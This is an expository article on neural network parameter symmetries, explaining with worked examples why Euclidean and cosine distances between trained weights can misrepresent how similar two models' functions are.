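# Why distances between trained model parameters can mislead: symmetries, shift invariance and non-unique optima in neural networks

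## Parameters, functions and what a distance between them would have to show

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Two networks with the same architecture have parameter lists of the same length, so anyone who has both can subtract one list from the other to measure how far apart they are. This is a weight-space distance, meaning a distance or similarity computed directly from the parameters, without running either network.

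Researchers can compare the weights of more and more models. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how large public repositories have turned trained weights into data that other programs now search, sort and even generate. Measuring the distance between two models' weights takes little compute and no test questions. It is less clear what that distance reveals about the models, because different weights can produce the same function and nearly equal weights can produce different functions.

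### How a list of numbers fixes a function

Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, wrote down a network small enough to count by hand. Its job is to predict which of four stable arrangements a cluster of three atoms will settle into, given the three distances between the atoms. Between the three inputs and the four outputs sit five hidden units, so called because their values are neither inputs nor outputs. Each hidden unit computes

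h = tanh(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are that unit's incoming weights and b is its bias, a constant it adds to the sum. The function tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, is the activation function. Many networks instead use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each output then takes a weighted sum of the five hidden values and adds a bias of its own. That makes 44 parameters in all. Large language models have billions, but the principle is the same: given the architecture, the list of parameters settles what comes out for every possible input.

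The four output scores are called logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For example, three logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training requires a single measure of how bad the answers are. For classification, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples. In the example above, the loss is about 0.41 if the first answer is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

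Training starts from randomly chosen parameters, called the initialisation, and repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts in the direction that lowers the loss. The final parameters depend on the initial ones. A local minimum is a setting of the parameters from which no small change lowers the loss. For the atom problem, Ballard and colleagues found 162 local minima in a network with three hidden units and 19,045 in one with six. Practitioners often discourage large weights by adding weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters.

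Two weight-space distances are in common use. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding parameters. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of parameters, each treated as an arrow from the origin. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

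One can also measure the distance between the functions themselves. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, feed both networks the same inputs, average the squared differences between their outputs and take the square root. They found that a few hundred examples are generally enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent. They proposed it because much of the field treats a change in parameters as a proxy for a change in function, without having tested whether the two are correlated.

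### Symmetries and orbits

A parameter symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a transformation g as a symmetry if f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every parameter setting θ and every input x. Examples include reordering the hidden units and adding the same constant to every logit before a softmax. The orbit of a setting is the set of all settings that symmetries can reach from it, all of which compute the same function.

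Zhao and colleagues distinguish parameter changes that preserve a network's output on every input from changes that preserve less. Some preserve only the loss. For example, if a linear network's training loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs, rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss. Other changes preserve the outputs only on particular data. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₁ equals x₂ in every training example, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects training. The weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) then give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. A still weaker kind of change preserves only an average over a data distribution, so every individual prediction may change. Two networks can therefore have equal loss, or even equal outputs on a whole test set, without computing the same function.

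Identifiability is the extent to which a network's function determines its parameters. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online notebook, states that one can recover at most the class of all weight settings that produce the same mapping from a network's inputs and outputs, not the particular setting that training reached. That class can be larger than an orbit of the familiar symmetries. For example, a single ReLU unit computing ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (a, b) = (0, −1), but no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other.

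### The smallest example: f(x) = abx

Tran, Guérand and colleagues (2026), in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks*, work through a function with two parameters, f(x) = abx. This is a network with one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output. Two settings of a and b give the same function exactly when they have the same product ab. Multiplying a by any nonzero number c and dividing b by c doesn't change the product, so this rescaling is a symmetry. If ab is not zero, rescaling can reach every setting that gives the same function. For example, the orbit of (1, 4), which is the set of all settings that rescaling can reach from it, is the whole curve ab = 4.

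The exception is the zero function, which any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 produces. Multiplying one parameter by c and dividing the other by c cannot move a point from one axis to the other, or away from the origin. The zero function therefore has three orbits: each axis without the origin, and the origin alone. Tran and colleagues set such cases aside because they fill a negligible part of the parameter space.

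A few pairs of settings show how the distances behave. The function distance here assumes inputs whose average square is 1, so it equals the difference between the two products.

| Two settings (a, b) | Functions | Function distance | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 4x and 4x | 0 | 4.24 | 0.47 |
| (1, 4) and (−1, −4) | 4x and 4x | 0 | 8.25 | −1 |
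| (1, 4) and (1, 3) | 4x and 3x | 1 | 1 | 0.997 |
| (1, 4) and (2, 8) | 4x and 16x | 12 | 4.12 | 1 |
| (100, 0.04) and (100, 0.03) | 4x and 3x | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.01 | 1.000 |

The parameters (1, 4) and (4, 1) compute the same function, while the output of (2, 8) is four times as large. Yet by Euclidean distance, (1, 4) is slightly farther from (4, 1) than from (2, 8), and it is closer still to (1, 3), which computes a different function. Cosine similarity does no better, since of these three points it ranks (2, 8) as most similar to (1, 4), though its function differs most, and (4, 1) as least similar, though its function is identical.

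An obvious fix is to treat all the settings that define one function as a single object, but the distance between these objects has to be defined with care. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* works in this space of weights "modulo their symmetries" and notes that it is not Euclidean. In the toy case, the orbits of 4x and 3x are the curves ab = 4 and ab = 3. They never meet, but the gap between them shrinks towards zero as a grows, as the last row of the table shows. Defining the distance between two functions as the smallest distance between their orbits would therefore make 4x and 3x indistinguishable.

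### The argument from distance to learning

Anyone who reads a weight-space distance as a statement about what two models have learned relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Models that learned the same thing have close weights.
2. Models with close weights learned the same thing.
3. So the distance between two models' weights measures how different the things they learned are.

The two premises support different inferences. Inferring that two models differ because their weights are far apart requires the premise that models which learned the same thing have close weights. Inferring that they are alike because their weights are close requires the converse, that models with close weights learned the same thing. The conclusion goes further than both premises together because it treats greater distance as greater difference, while the premises only cover whether weights are close or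 not.

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, come close to stating the argument when they write that "distance characterizes models' knowledge and similarity". They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model, RoBERTa-base, by training them further on narrower datasets. With 20 random seeds for each of twelve datasets, a clustering algorithm given only the weights grouped the models by dataset with 98% accuracy. When they grouped models by type of task instead, accuracy was 90%. These results support the argument, but they depended on all the models starting from the same base and on how distance was measured. Cosine similarity between the models' changes from the base worked, while Euclidean distance gave no clear clusters, probably, they suggest, because weights grow during training for reasons unrelated to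 the data.

Ballard and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in networks without a shared base. They trained a network with ten hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from many different configurations, and compared the resulting minima on 10,000 test images. Each minimum misclassified between 13% and 16% of the images, though not the same ones. For each pair of minima, the researchers counted the images that one got wrong and the other did not, and compared this count with the Euclidean distance between the weights. The two were highly correlated over a range of distances, but among the pairs farthest apart the disagreement was large and seemingly random. The researchers suspected that symmetries were the cause, and said a more rigorous distance would have to take them into account.

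Symmetries are the main objection to the claim that models which learned the same thing have close weights. If training can end at any point of an orbit, two runs that find the same function may end almost any distance apart. Benjamin and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a small image classifier from three random initialisations on 5,000 images. The three sets of weights began far apart and moved farther apart, while the functions began almost at the same place and followed nearly the same path through the early stage of training. Later the functions diverged as well. By then all three networks fitted the training images perfectly but classified only about half of the test images correctly, so their functions could still differ considerably. The early stage is therefore better evidence that networks can learn similar functions while their weights move apart.

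Two networks with close weights may also have learned different things, because networks are more sensitive to some parameter changes than to others. The same distance can produce a large change in behaviour or none. In the toy example, moving b by 0.01 changes the function by 0.01 when a is 1, and by 1 when a is 100.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies a simple test for the first of these problems that works for any measurement. The test is to move the parameters along their orbit, keeping the architecture and the learned function fixed, and see whether the measurement changes. If it does, it depends on the choice of parameters as well as on the function. Raw Euclidean distance and raw cosine similarity both fail this test on f(x) = abx.

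### Three meanings of "learned the same thing"

Saying that two models "learned the same thing" can mean that they produce the same outputs, perform the same internal computation or have the same origin. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

In the plainest sense, two models are the same if they give the same answers. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from different random seeds. Each had to tell from 128 numbers whether an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, has rank 0 or rank 1. On the test set, any two models agreed on 99.2% of curves on average. Part of that agreement follows from accuracy alone, because two models that are each right about 99% of the time can disagree on at most about 2% of the curves, even if they never make the same mistake.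 The observed disagreement of 0.8% means that two models typically shared somewhat more than half of their errors.

Konda then measured accuracy along the straight line from one model's weights to another's. Accuracy collapsed for all 1,225 pairs, falling to an average of about 44% at the lowest point, which is worse than guessing. This drop is a form of loss barrier, the rise in loss along the line between two networks. It shows that averaging the weights of two models that agree can destroy the accuracy they both have. Konda attributes the barriers to symmetries but did not align the networks' hidden units before measuring, so the experiment does not show how much of each barrier symmetries explain.

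Two models share an internal computation only if they reach their answers by the same steps, which is a stricter test than producing the same outputs. There is some evidence that Konda's models meet this test too. In every one, the first layer attended at least twice as strongly to positions with prime numbers as to the others, which fits the mathematics of the problem. But Konda worked out the mechanism in detail for only one representative model, and in that model the positions receiving the most attention were not always the ones that influenced the answer. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) built networks with more hidden units than the task required and compared the patterns of similarity among their internal activations. These patterns could be nearly uncorrelated between networks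 computing exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks computing different ones.

Two models have the same origin, or lineage, if they share an initialisation or if one was trained from the other's weights. Weights have an advantage over behaviour for detecting this, because later training can leave some of their features unchanged. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) summarises each large language model with two short lists of statistics. One records how widely the weights in each matrix are spread. The other records how the matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs, group together. Both lists were similar within a model family and very different across families. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, the spread shifted to reflect the new data, but the grouping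 stayed the same as in the pretrained model.

A shared origin also makes raw weights easier to compare. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains that independently trained networks can learn the same function and still appear far apart because their hidden units come in different orders, whereas models fine-tuned from one base largely keep its order. Models from the same base can still do different things, as with the RoBERTa models that Gueta and colleagues clustered, which shared a base but were trained on twelve different datasets.

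## Adding a constant to every output score: the softmax shift

Two networks can have identical hidden layers, with every unit in the same order, and produce the same probabilities even though their last-layer parameters are far apart. This is possible because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This property is called shift invariance.

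The logits (2, 1, 0) from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For the logits (102, 101, 100), every exponential in the softmax is e¹⁰⁰ times as large, and so is their sum. The factor cancels and the probabilities are the same. For any constant s,

e^(zᵢ + s) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + s) = e^s e^(zᵢ) / (e^s Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Conversely, two sets of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit, because the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

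The weights can be shifted in the same way. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each of its K classes. In a language model, the classes are tokens (the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary), and the rows are its output embeddings. The logit of class k is wₖ·h + bₖ, where wₖ is the row, bₖ is a bias and h is the hidden state, the list of values from the layer below. Adding the same vector c to every row raises every logit by c·h. This amount depends on the input but is the same for every class, so the probabilities don't change. Zhao and colleagues list this as the softmax's translation symmetry. Adding the same number to every bias also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

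Adding c to all K rows of the weight matrix moves each row by ‖c‖, the length of c, so the matrix as a whole moves by √K·‖c‖. In a language model with 50,304 tokens, adding the same vector of length 1 to every row moves the matrix by about 224 without changing any prediction.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, one hidden value h and weights (2, 1, 0). The weights (102, 101, 100) define the same classifier, while (1, 2, 0) define a different one, which prefers the second class to the first whenever h is positive. Yet the Euclidean distance from (2, 1, 0) is 173 to the equivalent classifier and only 1.41 to the different one. Cosine similarity also ranks the different classifier as closer, at 0.80 compared with 0.78 for the equivalent one.

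### Splitting the distance between two output layers

This symmetry is unusually easy to remove. Subtract one output matrix from another, and call the rows of the difference dₖ and their mean d̄. Then

Σₖ ‖dₖ‖² = Σₖ ‖dₖ − d̄‖² + K‖d̄‖²

The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The first term on the right is the centred part of the squared distance, and the second is the mean part. The mean part comes from adding the same vector to every row, which doesn't change the probabilities. If two output layers have the same biases but give different probabilities for the same hidden state, their weights must therefore differ in the centred part. In the three-class example, the equivalent classifiers differ by (100, 100, 100), and its squared length of 30,000 belongs entirely to the mean part. The difference between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) belongs entirely to the centred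 part.

Anyone comparing two output layers can therefore first subtract each matrix's mean row from all its rows, which is also sensible before interpreting the rows. The centred matrix is a canonical form that represents all the shifted copies. The distance between two centred matrices is the smallest distance between their orbits under the shift. The smallest distance between orbits was useless for f(x) = abx, because the orbits of different functions come arbitrarily close together. Here the orbits are flat and parallel, so the distance between them is the same everywhere and is zero only for equivalent layers. However, centring assumes that both layers receive the same hidden state. Separately trained networks usually order their hidden units differently, and subtracting the mean row does not correct for this.

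The effect of the mean part depends first on the number of classes, K. If all the weights in both matrices are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, as they roughly are at initialisation, the mean part makes up 1/K of the expected squared distance, because averaging K independent rows divides their variance by K. With two classes that is half, which inflates the Euclidean distance by about 41%. With ten classes the inflation is about 5%. With 50,304 tokens the mean part is 0.002% of the squared distance, which is negligible unless training enlarges it.

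### What training does to the mean row

Plain gradient descent moves the individual rows but leaves their average unchanged. For one example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to row k is (pₖ − yₖ)h, where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the y's each add up to 1, so the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. If the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the three factors pₖ − yₖ are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, point out that the average also stays fixed with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step.

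So under plain gradient descent, the mean row keeps its random starting value throughout training. The gap between two runs' mean rows stays at its initial value whatever the runs learn, and it is zero if they had the same start. The mean part of the distance is therefore evidence about the models' origin but not about what they have learned.

If adding the same constant to a group of parameters leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient has no component along that shift, so gradient descent in very small steps conserves the sum of those parameters. With weight decay of strength λ, the sum is instead multiplied by e^(−λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. This factor doesn't depend on the data or the task. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived both results in *Neural Mechanics* from a general connection between symmetries and conserved quantities. They also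 trained VGG-16, an image classifier, with several strengths of weight decay, and the column sums of its last layer followed the predicted curves almost exactly.

The decay can be slow. After 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 leaves 67% of the initial mean row, while 0.001 leaves about 2%. Two runs that differ only in weight decay will therefore end with different mean rows, whether or not their predictions differ.

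### How penalties fix the shift

If training reaches a minimum of the penalised loss, the penalty alone determines the shift. The unpenalised loss is the same for every shifted copy of the weights, so the minimum must be the copy with the smallest penalty. Statisticians meet this in multinomial regression, which is a softmax layer applied directly to the input features. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, fit such models with ridge penalties, lasso penalties and mixtures of the two. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, like weight decay, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values.

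Subtracting the same number c from all K class weights of one feature leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so c affects only the penalty. The ridge penalty Σₖ (wₖ − c)² is smallest when c is the mean of the weights, so at a ridge optimum their mean is zero. The lasso penalty Σₖ |wₖ − c| is smallest when c is their median, so at a lasso optimum their median is zero. A mixture of the two penalties gives a shift between the mean and the median. For example, ridge shifts the weights (5, 1, 0) to (3, −1, −2), while the lasso shifts them to (4, 0, −1). The two results give the same probabilities but are 1.73 apart.

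With an even number of classes, the lasso penalty may not determine a unique shift. For two classes with weights 1 and 0, subtracting any number between 0 and 1 from both weights gives a total penalty of 1. If the penalty excludes the biases, as it often does, it doesn't determine their common shift either.

A third convention is to choose a reference class and subtract its weights from those of every other class. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes this convention, which needs K − 1 weight vectors instead of K. It removes the redundancy but makes distances depend on the arbitrary choice of reference class. For example, one-feature classifiers with weights (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 3) are 4.24 apart if the third class is the reference and 3 apart if the first is. Centring treats all classes alike and gives a distance of 2.45.

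### Adam and the drift of the mean row

Most developers of language models train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. Because of this division, the steps of the rows no longer add up to zero, even though their gradients still do. In the three-class example, with h = 1, the first Adam step moves every weight by the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. The weight of the correct class goes up by η and the other two go down by η, so the mean weight falls by η/3.

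In a language model the imbalance persists because tokens differ greatly in frequency. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the squared gradient of a token's output embedding is, on average, roughly proportional to how often the token occurs. Adam therefore enlarges the steps of rare tokens relative to those of common ones. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also tested a modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, which divides all the output embeddings' steps by a shared estimate, so the steps sum to zero again.

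The table shows the length of the mean row divided by the average row length in their trained models. For independent random rows, this ratio would be about 0.004.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.45 | 0.03 | not tested |
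| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | not tested |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.40 | 0.06 | not tested |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | not tested |

The square of this ratio is an upper limit on the mean row's share of the matrix's total squared size. The limit is 67% for the small model trained the longest and between 16% and 20% for the larger ones, so the 1/K rule can't be relied on for a matrix trained with Adam. These models used the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so gradients from the input side also moved it. The embeddings were also exempt from weight decay, which would have counteracted the drift. But the columns differ only in the optimiser used for the embeddings, and the drift is large only with ordinary Adam.

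The effect of this drift on the distance between two models depends on whether they share a starting point. If Adam trained them from separate starts and their mean rows drifted in unrelated directions, the drift inflates the distance by about as much as it inflates each matrix's norm. If both started from the same pretrained model, subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels the drift they inherited from it.

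### When a harmless shift causes trouble

The drift has also attracted attention because it can ruin expensive training runs. The average of a language model's logits equals the mean row multiplied by the hidden state, so as the mean row grows, all the logits can move far from zero together. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Between 128 and 256, the widely used 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers.

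Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, repeat an example with eleven logits, one equal to 128.5 and ten equal to 128. The larger logit's correct probability is 0.142. If the computer rounds 128.5 down to 128 in bfloat16, all eleven logits become equal and that probability falls to 0.091. Subtracting 128 from every logit before rounding would avoid the error, since bfloat16 represents 0.5 exactly.

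In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rounding explains a failure in which training looks healthy for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. They trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens with three levels of precision in the output layer. The lowest-precision runs failed first and the intermediate ones later, while the 32-bit runs remained stable for all five random seeds. The logits grew at all three levels, so growth alone cannot explain the failures. The experiments omitted weight decay, which delays the failures, and used a much higher learning rate than usual to provoke them in small models, so the results may not carry over fully to ordinary training at large scale.

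Developers can prevent the drift in several ways, which place the weights at different points of the same orbit. The most common is z-loss, which came out of the training of PaLM, a Google language model. It adds a small multiple of (log Z)² to the training loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Adding s to every logit adds s to log Z, so z-loss depends on the shift, unlike the cross-entropy. It is lowest when Z = 1, which doesn't make the average logit zero. For example, if all 50,304 logits were equal, each would have to be −10.8 for Z to equal 1. Stollenwerk and colleagues measured negative average logits in models trained with z-loss.

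They instead proposed subtracting the mean row of the output matrix from each row after every training step. This keeps the average logit at exactly zero without changing the probabilities or gradients. In models of 16 to 221 million parameters, it made training less sensitive to the learning rate than z-loss did, and weight decay helped least. Chen and colleagues tried a third approach, using gradient descent with momentum for the output layer and Adam for the rest of the model. All three methods prevented the late failures and kept the rounding error small.

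The choice among these methods complicates weight comparisons. Two models can have output matrices with very different mean rows simply because one developer used z-loss and the other used centring.

### The softmax inside attention

Transformers also apply a softmax inside every attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. For each position, the head computes a query vector q, along with a key vector kⱼ and a value vector for every position j it can draw on. A softmax turns the scores q·kⱼ into probabilities, and the head outputs the average of the value vectors weighted by those probabilities.

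Many models add a bias vector b to every key, which changes the score from q·kⱼ to q·kⱼ + q·b. The extra term is the same for every position j, so the softmax cancels it. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proved this. A query bias doesn't cancel, because its product with the key varies from position to position. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) also derives that the key bias is redundant, because only differences between scores affect attention.

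Namazifar and colleagues replaced all the key biases in pretrained RoBERTa and BART models with random numbers between −5 and 5. On 100 sentences, no entry of the final hidden states changed by more than 0.0001, and they attribute these small changes to rounding. RoBERTa-large kept its accuracy of 96.4% on a sentiment classification test. Randomizing its query biases in the same way cut accuracy to 70.1%, and randomizing its value biases cut it to 49.1%. RoBERTa-large has 24 layers with 1,024 key-bias numbers each, so the random replacements form a vector with a Euclidean length of about 450. A weight-space distance that includes these biases could therefore be very large even though the model behaves as before.

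The attention weights add up to 1, so a value bias adds the same vector to the head's output at every position. Changing the value bias alone therefore changes the function, which is consistent with the sharp drop for value biases. But an output bias later in the layer can supply the same vector, so *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) is also right to call value biases irrelevant in multi-head attention. Unlike key biases, they are redundant only when one can adjust the output bias to compensate.

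A key bias does not cancel if the model adds it before applying rotary position encoding, which many recent language models use. This method rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position before taking their dot product, so the bias's contribution to a score depends on the distance between the two positions. For example, if the query and the bias are both (1, 0) and the rotation is one radian per position, the bias adds 1 to the score for the query's own position, 0.54 to the score one position away and −0.42 to the score two positions away. A bias added after the rotation would still cancel. Normalising the keys after adding the bias also prevents cancellation, because the bias changes the lengths of different keys by different amounts.

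### Where the shift is not a symmetry

Shift invariance is guaranteed only if the output matrix affects the network solely through the softmax, so the rest of the network has to be checked before discarding the mean row. A common exception is a language model with tied embeddings, which uses one matrix both to read tokens in and to score them at the output. Adding c to every row still leaves the softmax unaffected, but it also adds c to every vector that enters the first layer. Centring a tied matrix after training can therefore change the model's behaviour. Stollenwerk and colleagues got similar results from centring with and without tying, but they centred after each training step, so the rest of the network could adapt.

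This problem has a workaround in models like GPT-2, which add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Subtracting c from every position vector cancels the change at the input, so the two shifts together are a symmetry, although neither shift is a symmetry alone. The workaround isn't available in models that encode position only by rotation, because they have no position vectors to adjust.

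Some models cap their logits before the softmax. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each logit z with c·tanh(z/c), which keeps it between −c and c. With a cap of 30, the logits (2, 1, 0) and their probabilities barely change. Adding 100 to each logit gives (102, 101, 100), which the cap reduces to values just below 30, and the probabilities become 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332. Removing the mean row from such a model could therefore change its predictions.

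The shift also matters when something other than a softmax uses the logits. In a classifier that gives each label an independent probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), adding 100 to a logit of 0 raises the probability from 0.5 to almost exactly 1. Training a small model to match a larger one's logits by squared error heavily penalises a shift common to all the logits, even though that shift does not affect the larger model's probabilities.

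The same problem can arise when comparing outputs instead of weights. The Euclidean distance between the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) is about 173, but softmax gives both the same probabilities, so the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is zero. A distance between functions is unaffected by the shift only if one computes it from the probabilities or first subtracts the average logit for each input.

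## Swapping, duplicating and cancelling hidden units

The order in which a network lists its hidden units is arbitrary. Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, whose incoming weights are (1, 3) and outgoing weights (2, −1). It computes

f(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(3x)

where σ is the activation function. Swapping the units gives incoming weights (3, 1) and outgoing weights (−1, 2), and the output is the same sum with its terms in the other order. This freedom is permutation symmetry. The parameter lists (1, 3, 2, −1) and (3, 1, −1, 2) define the same function, but they lie 5.10 apart and their cosine similarity is only 0.13.

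By comparison, changing the last outgoing weight from −1 to 0 moves the parameters by a distance of only 1, and the cosine similarity between the old and new parameters is 0.97. With ReLU units, however, this change turns the output for positive x from −x into 2x.

In a deeper network, reordering the units of one hidden layer shuffles the rows of its weight matrix, the entries of its bias vector and the columns of the next layer's matrix. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, which is about 10^1166 for 512 units. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the total for the network is the product of the layers' counts.

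These copies are mostly far apart. In a network with one hidden layer, describe each unit by a vector u that holds its incoming and outgoing weights. Averaged over all n! orders, the cosine similarity between the network and its reordered copies is

n‖ū‖² / Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²

where ū is the mean of the unit vectors. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, this is about 1/n, or 0.002 for 512 units. Two unrelated random networks also have a cosine similarity near zero. Raw weights therefore can't distinguish a shuffled copy of a network from a network that has nothing to do with it.

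Networks with tanh units have a further symmetry. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to both units in the example reverses the sign of every parameter, giving a distance of 7.75 from the original parameters and a cosine similarity of −1. Counting both reorderings and sign flips, a layer of n tanh units has 2ⁿn! equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) allows a similar flip, but a constant must also be added to the next layer's bias, because reversing the sign of z changes an activation of p to 1 − p.

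### Channels, attention heads and experts

The same reasoning applies wherever a network contains several parts of the same form whose order doesn't matter. Zhao and colleagues describe it for attention heads. It also applies to the channels of a convolutional layer in an image network, where each channel is the output of one small filter that slides across the image. Another example is the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which are subnetworks. A router sends each token to a few of them.

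| Component | What has to move together | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with 512 hidden units | A unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights | about 10^1166 |
| Convolutional layer with 64 channels | A filter, its bias and normalisation settings, and the next layer's weights for that channel | about 10^89 |
| Attention layer with 12 heads | A head's query, key and value matrices and its slice of the output matrix | 479 million |
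| Mixture of 8 experts | A whole expert and its row of the router | 40,320 |

The symmetries also nest, since the hidden units inside each expert have an order of their own.

Some parts of a network can't be reordered freely. The positions within a convolutional filter correspond to neighbouring pixels, so they can't change places. In many networks, residual connections add a layer's input to its output entry by entry, so all the layers that contribute to the same running sum must use the same order for its entries. In some language models, several query heads share one set of keys and values. A query head can change places with another in its group, but it can't move to a different group by itself.

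### What a tanh network's function determines

Checking that these changes preserve the function is easy, but proving that no others do is much harder. If no others did, we could decide whether two networks compute the same function by undoing a short list of symmetries. Robert Hecht-Nielsen drew attention to permutation symmetry in 1990 and posed this uniqueness problem.

Héctor Sussmann solved it in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for functions of the form

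f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

A network of this kind is reducible if some unit has an outgoing weight aᵢ or an incoming weight bᵢ of zero, or if two units have the same pair (b, c), either exactly or with both signs reversed. Sussmann showed that these are exactly the networks whose function a smaller network could compute. Two irreducible networks compute the same function only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. Almost all parameter settings are irreducible.

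The theorem leads to a canonical form, found by flipping each unit whose incoming weight is negative, then sorting the units by incoming weight and breaking ties by bias. Two irreducible networks are equivalent exactly when they have the same canonical form. Farrugia-Roberts extended the procedure to reducible networks by first merging or removing the redundant units.

This canonical form is a good test of exact equivalence but a poor basis for measuring distance. Suppose two units have incoming weights of 1.01 and 1.00 and outgoing weights of 5 and −5. Lowering 1.01 to 0.99 moves the original parameters by 0.02, but it reverses the sorted order, so the canonical parameters jump by 14.1. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* proposes that networks that are close together should ideally have canonical forms that are also close together, which sorting doesn't guarantee.

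*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, proves that the function of a tanh network of any depth determines the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to swaps and sign flips. The proof requires that every weight and bias is nonzero, that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value, and that the ratios of certain weights are not fractions with denominators below a fixed bound. Nearly all networks meet these conditions. The proof extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points. The spacing of these points for the first layer gives the sizes of its weights. The corresponding points for each later layer cluster around those of the previous layer, in a pattern that determines the remaining weights.

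*On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* shows that the swaps and sign flips of tanh networks form a group, so one can combine and undo them freely. According to Farrugia-Roberts, the same work established that they generate all the analytic (roughly, very smooth) symmetries that hold at every parameter setting. This result alone does not rule out additional equivalents of a particular network, which are common in deep ReLU networks.

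### What a ReLU network's function determines

The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet along folds, where a hidden unit switches on or off. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used the folds to work out a network's weights from its outputs alone. With two inputs, the fold of a first-layer unit is the straight line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. Its position gives the weights and bias up to a common factor. The fold of a later unit bends where it crosses the fold of an earlier one, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units.

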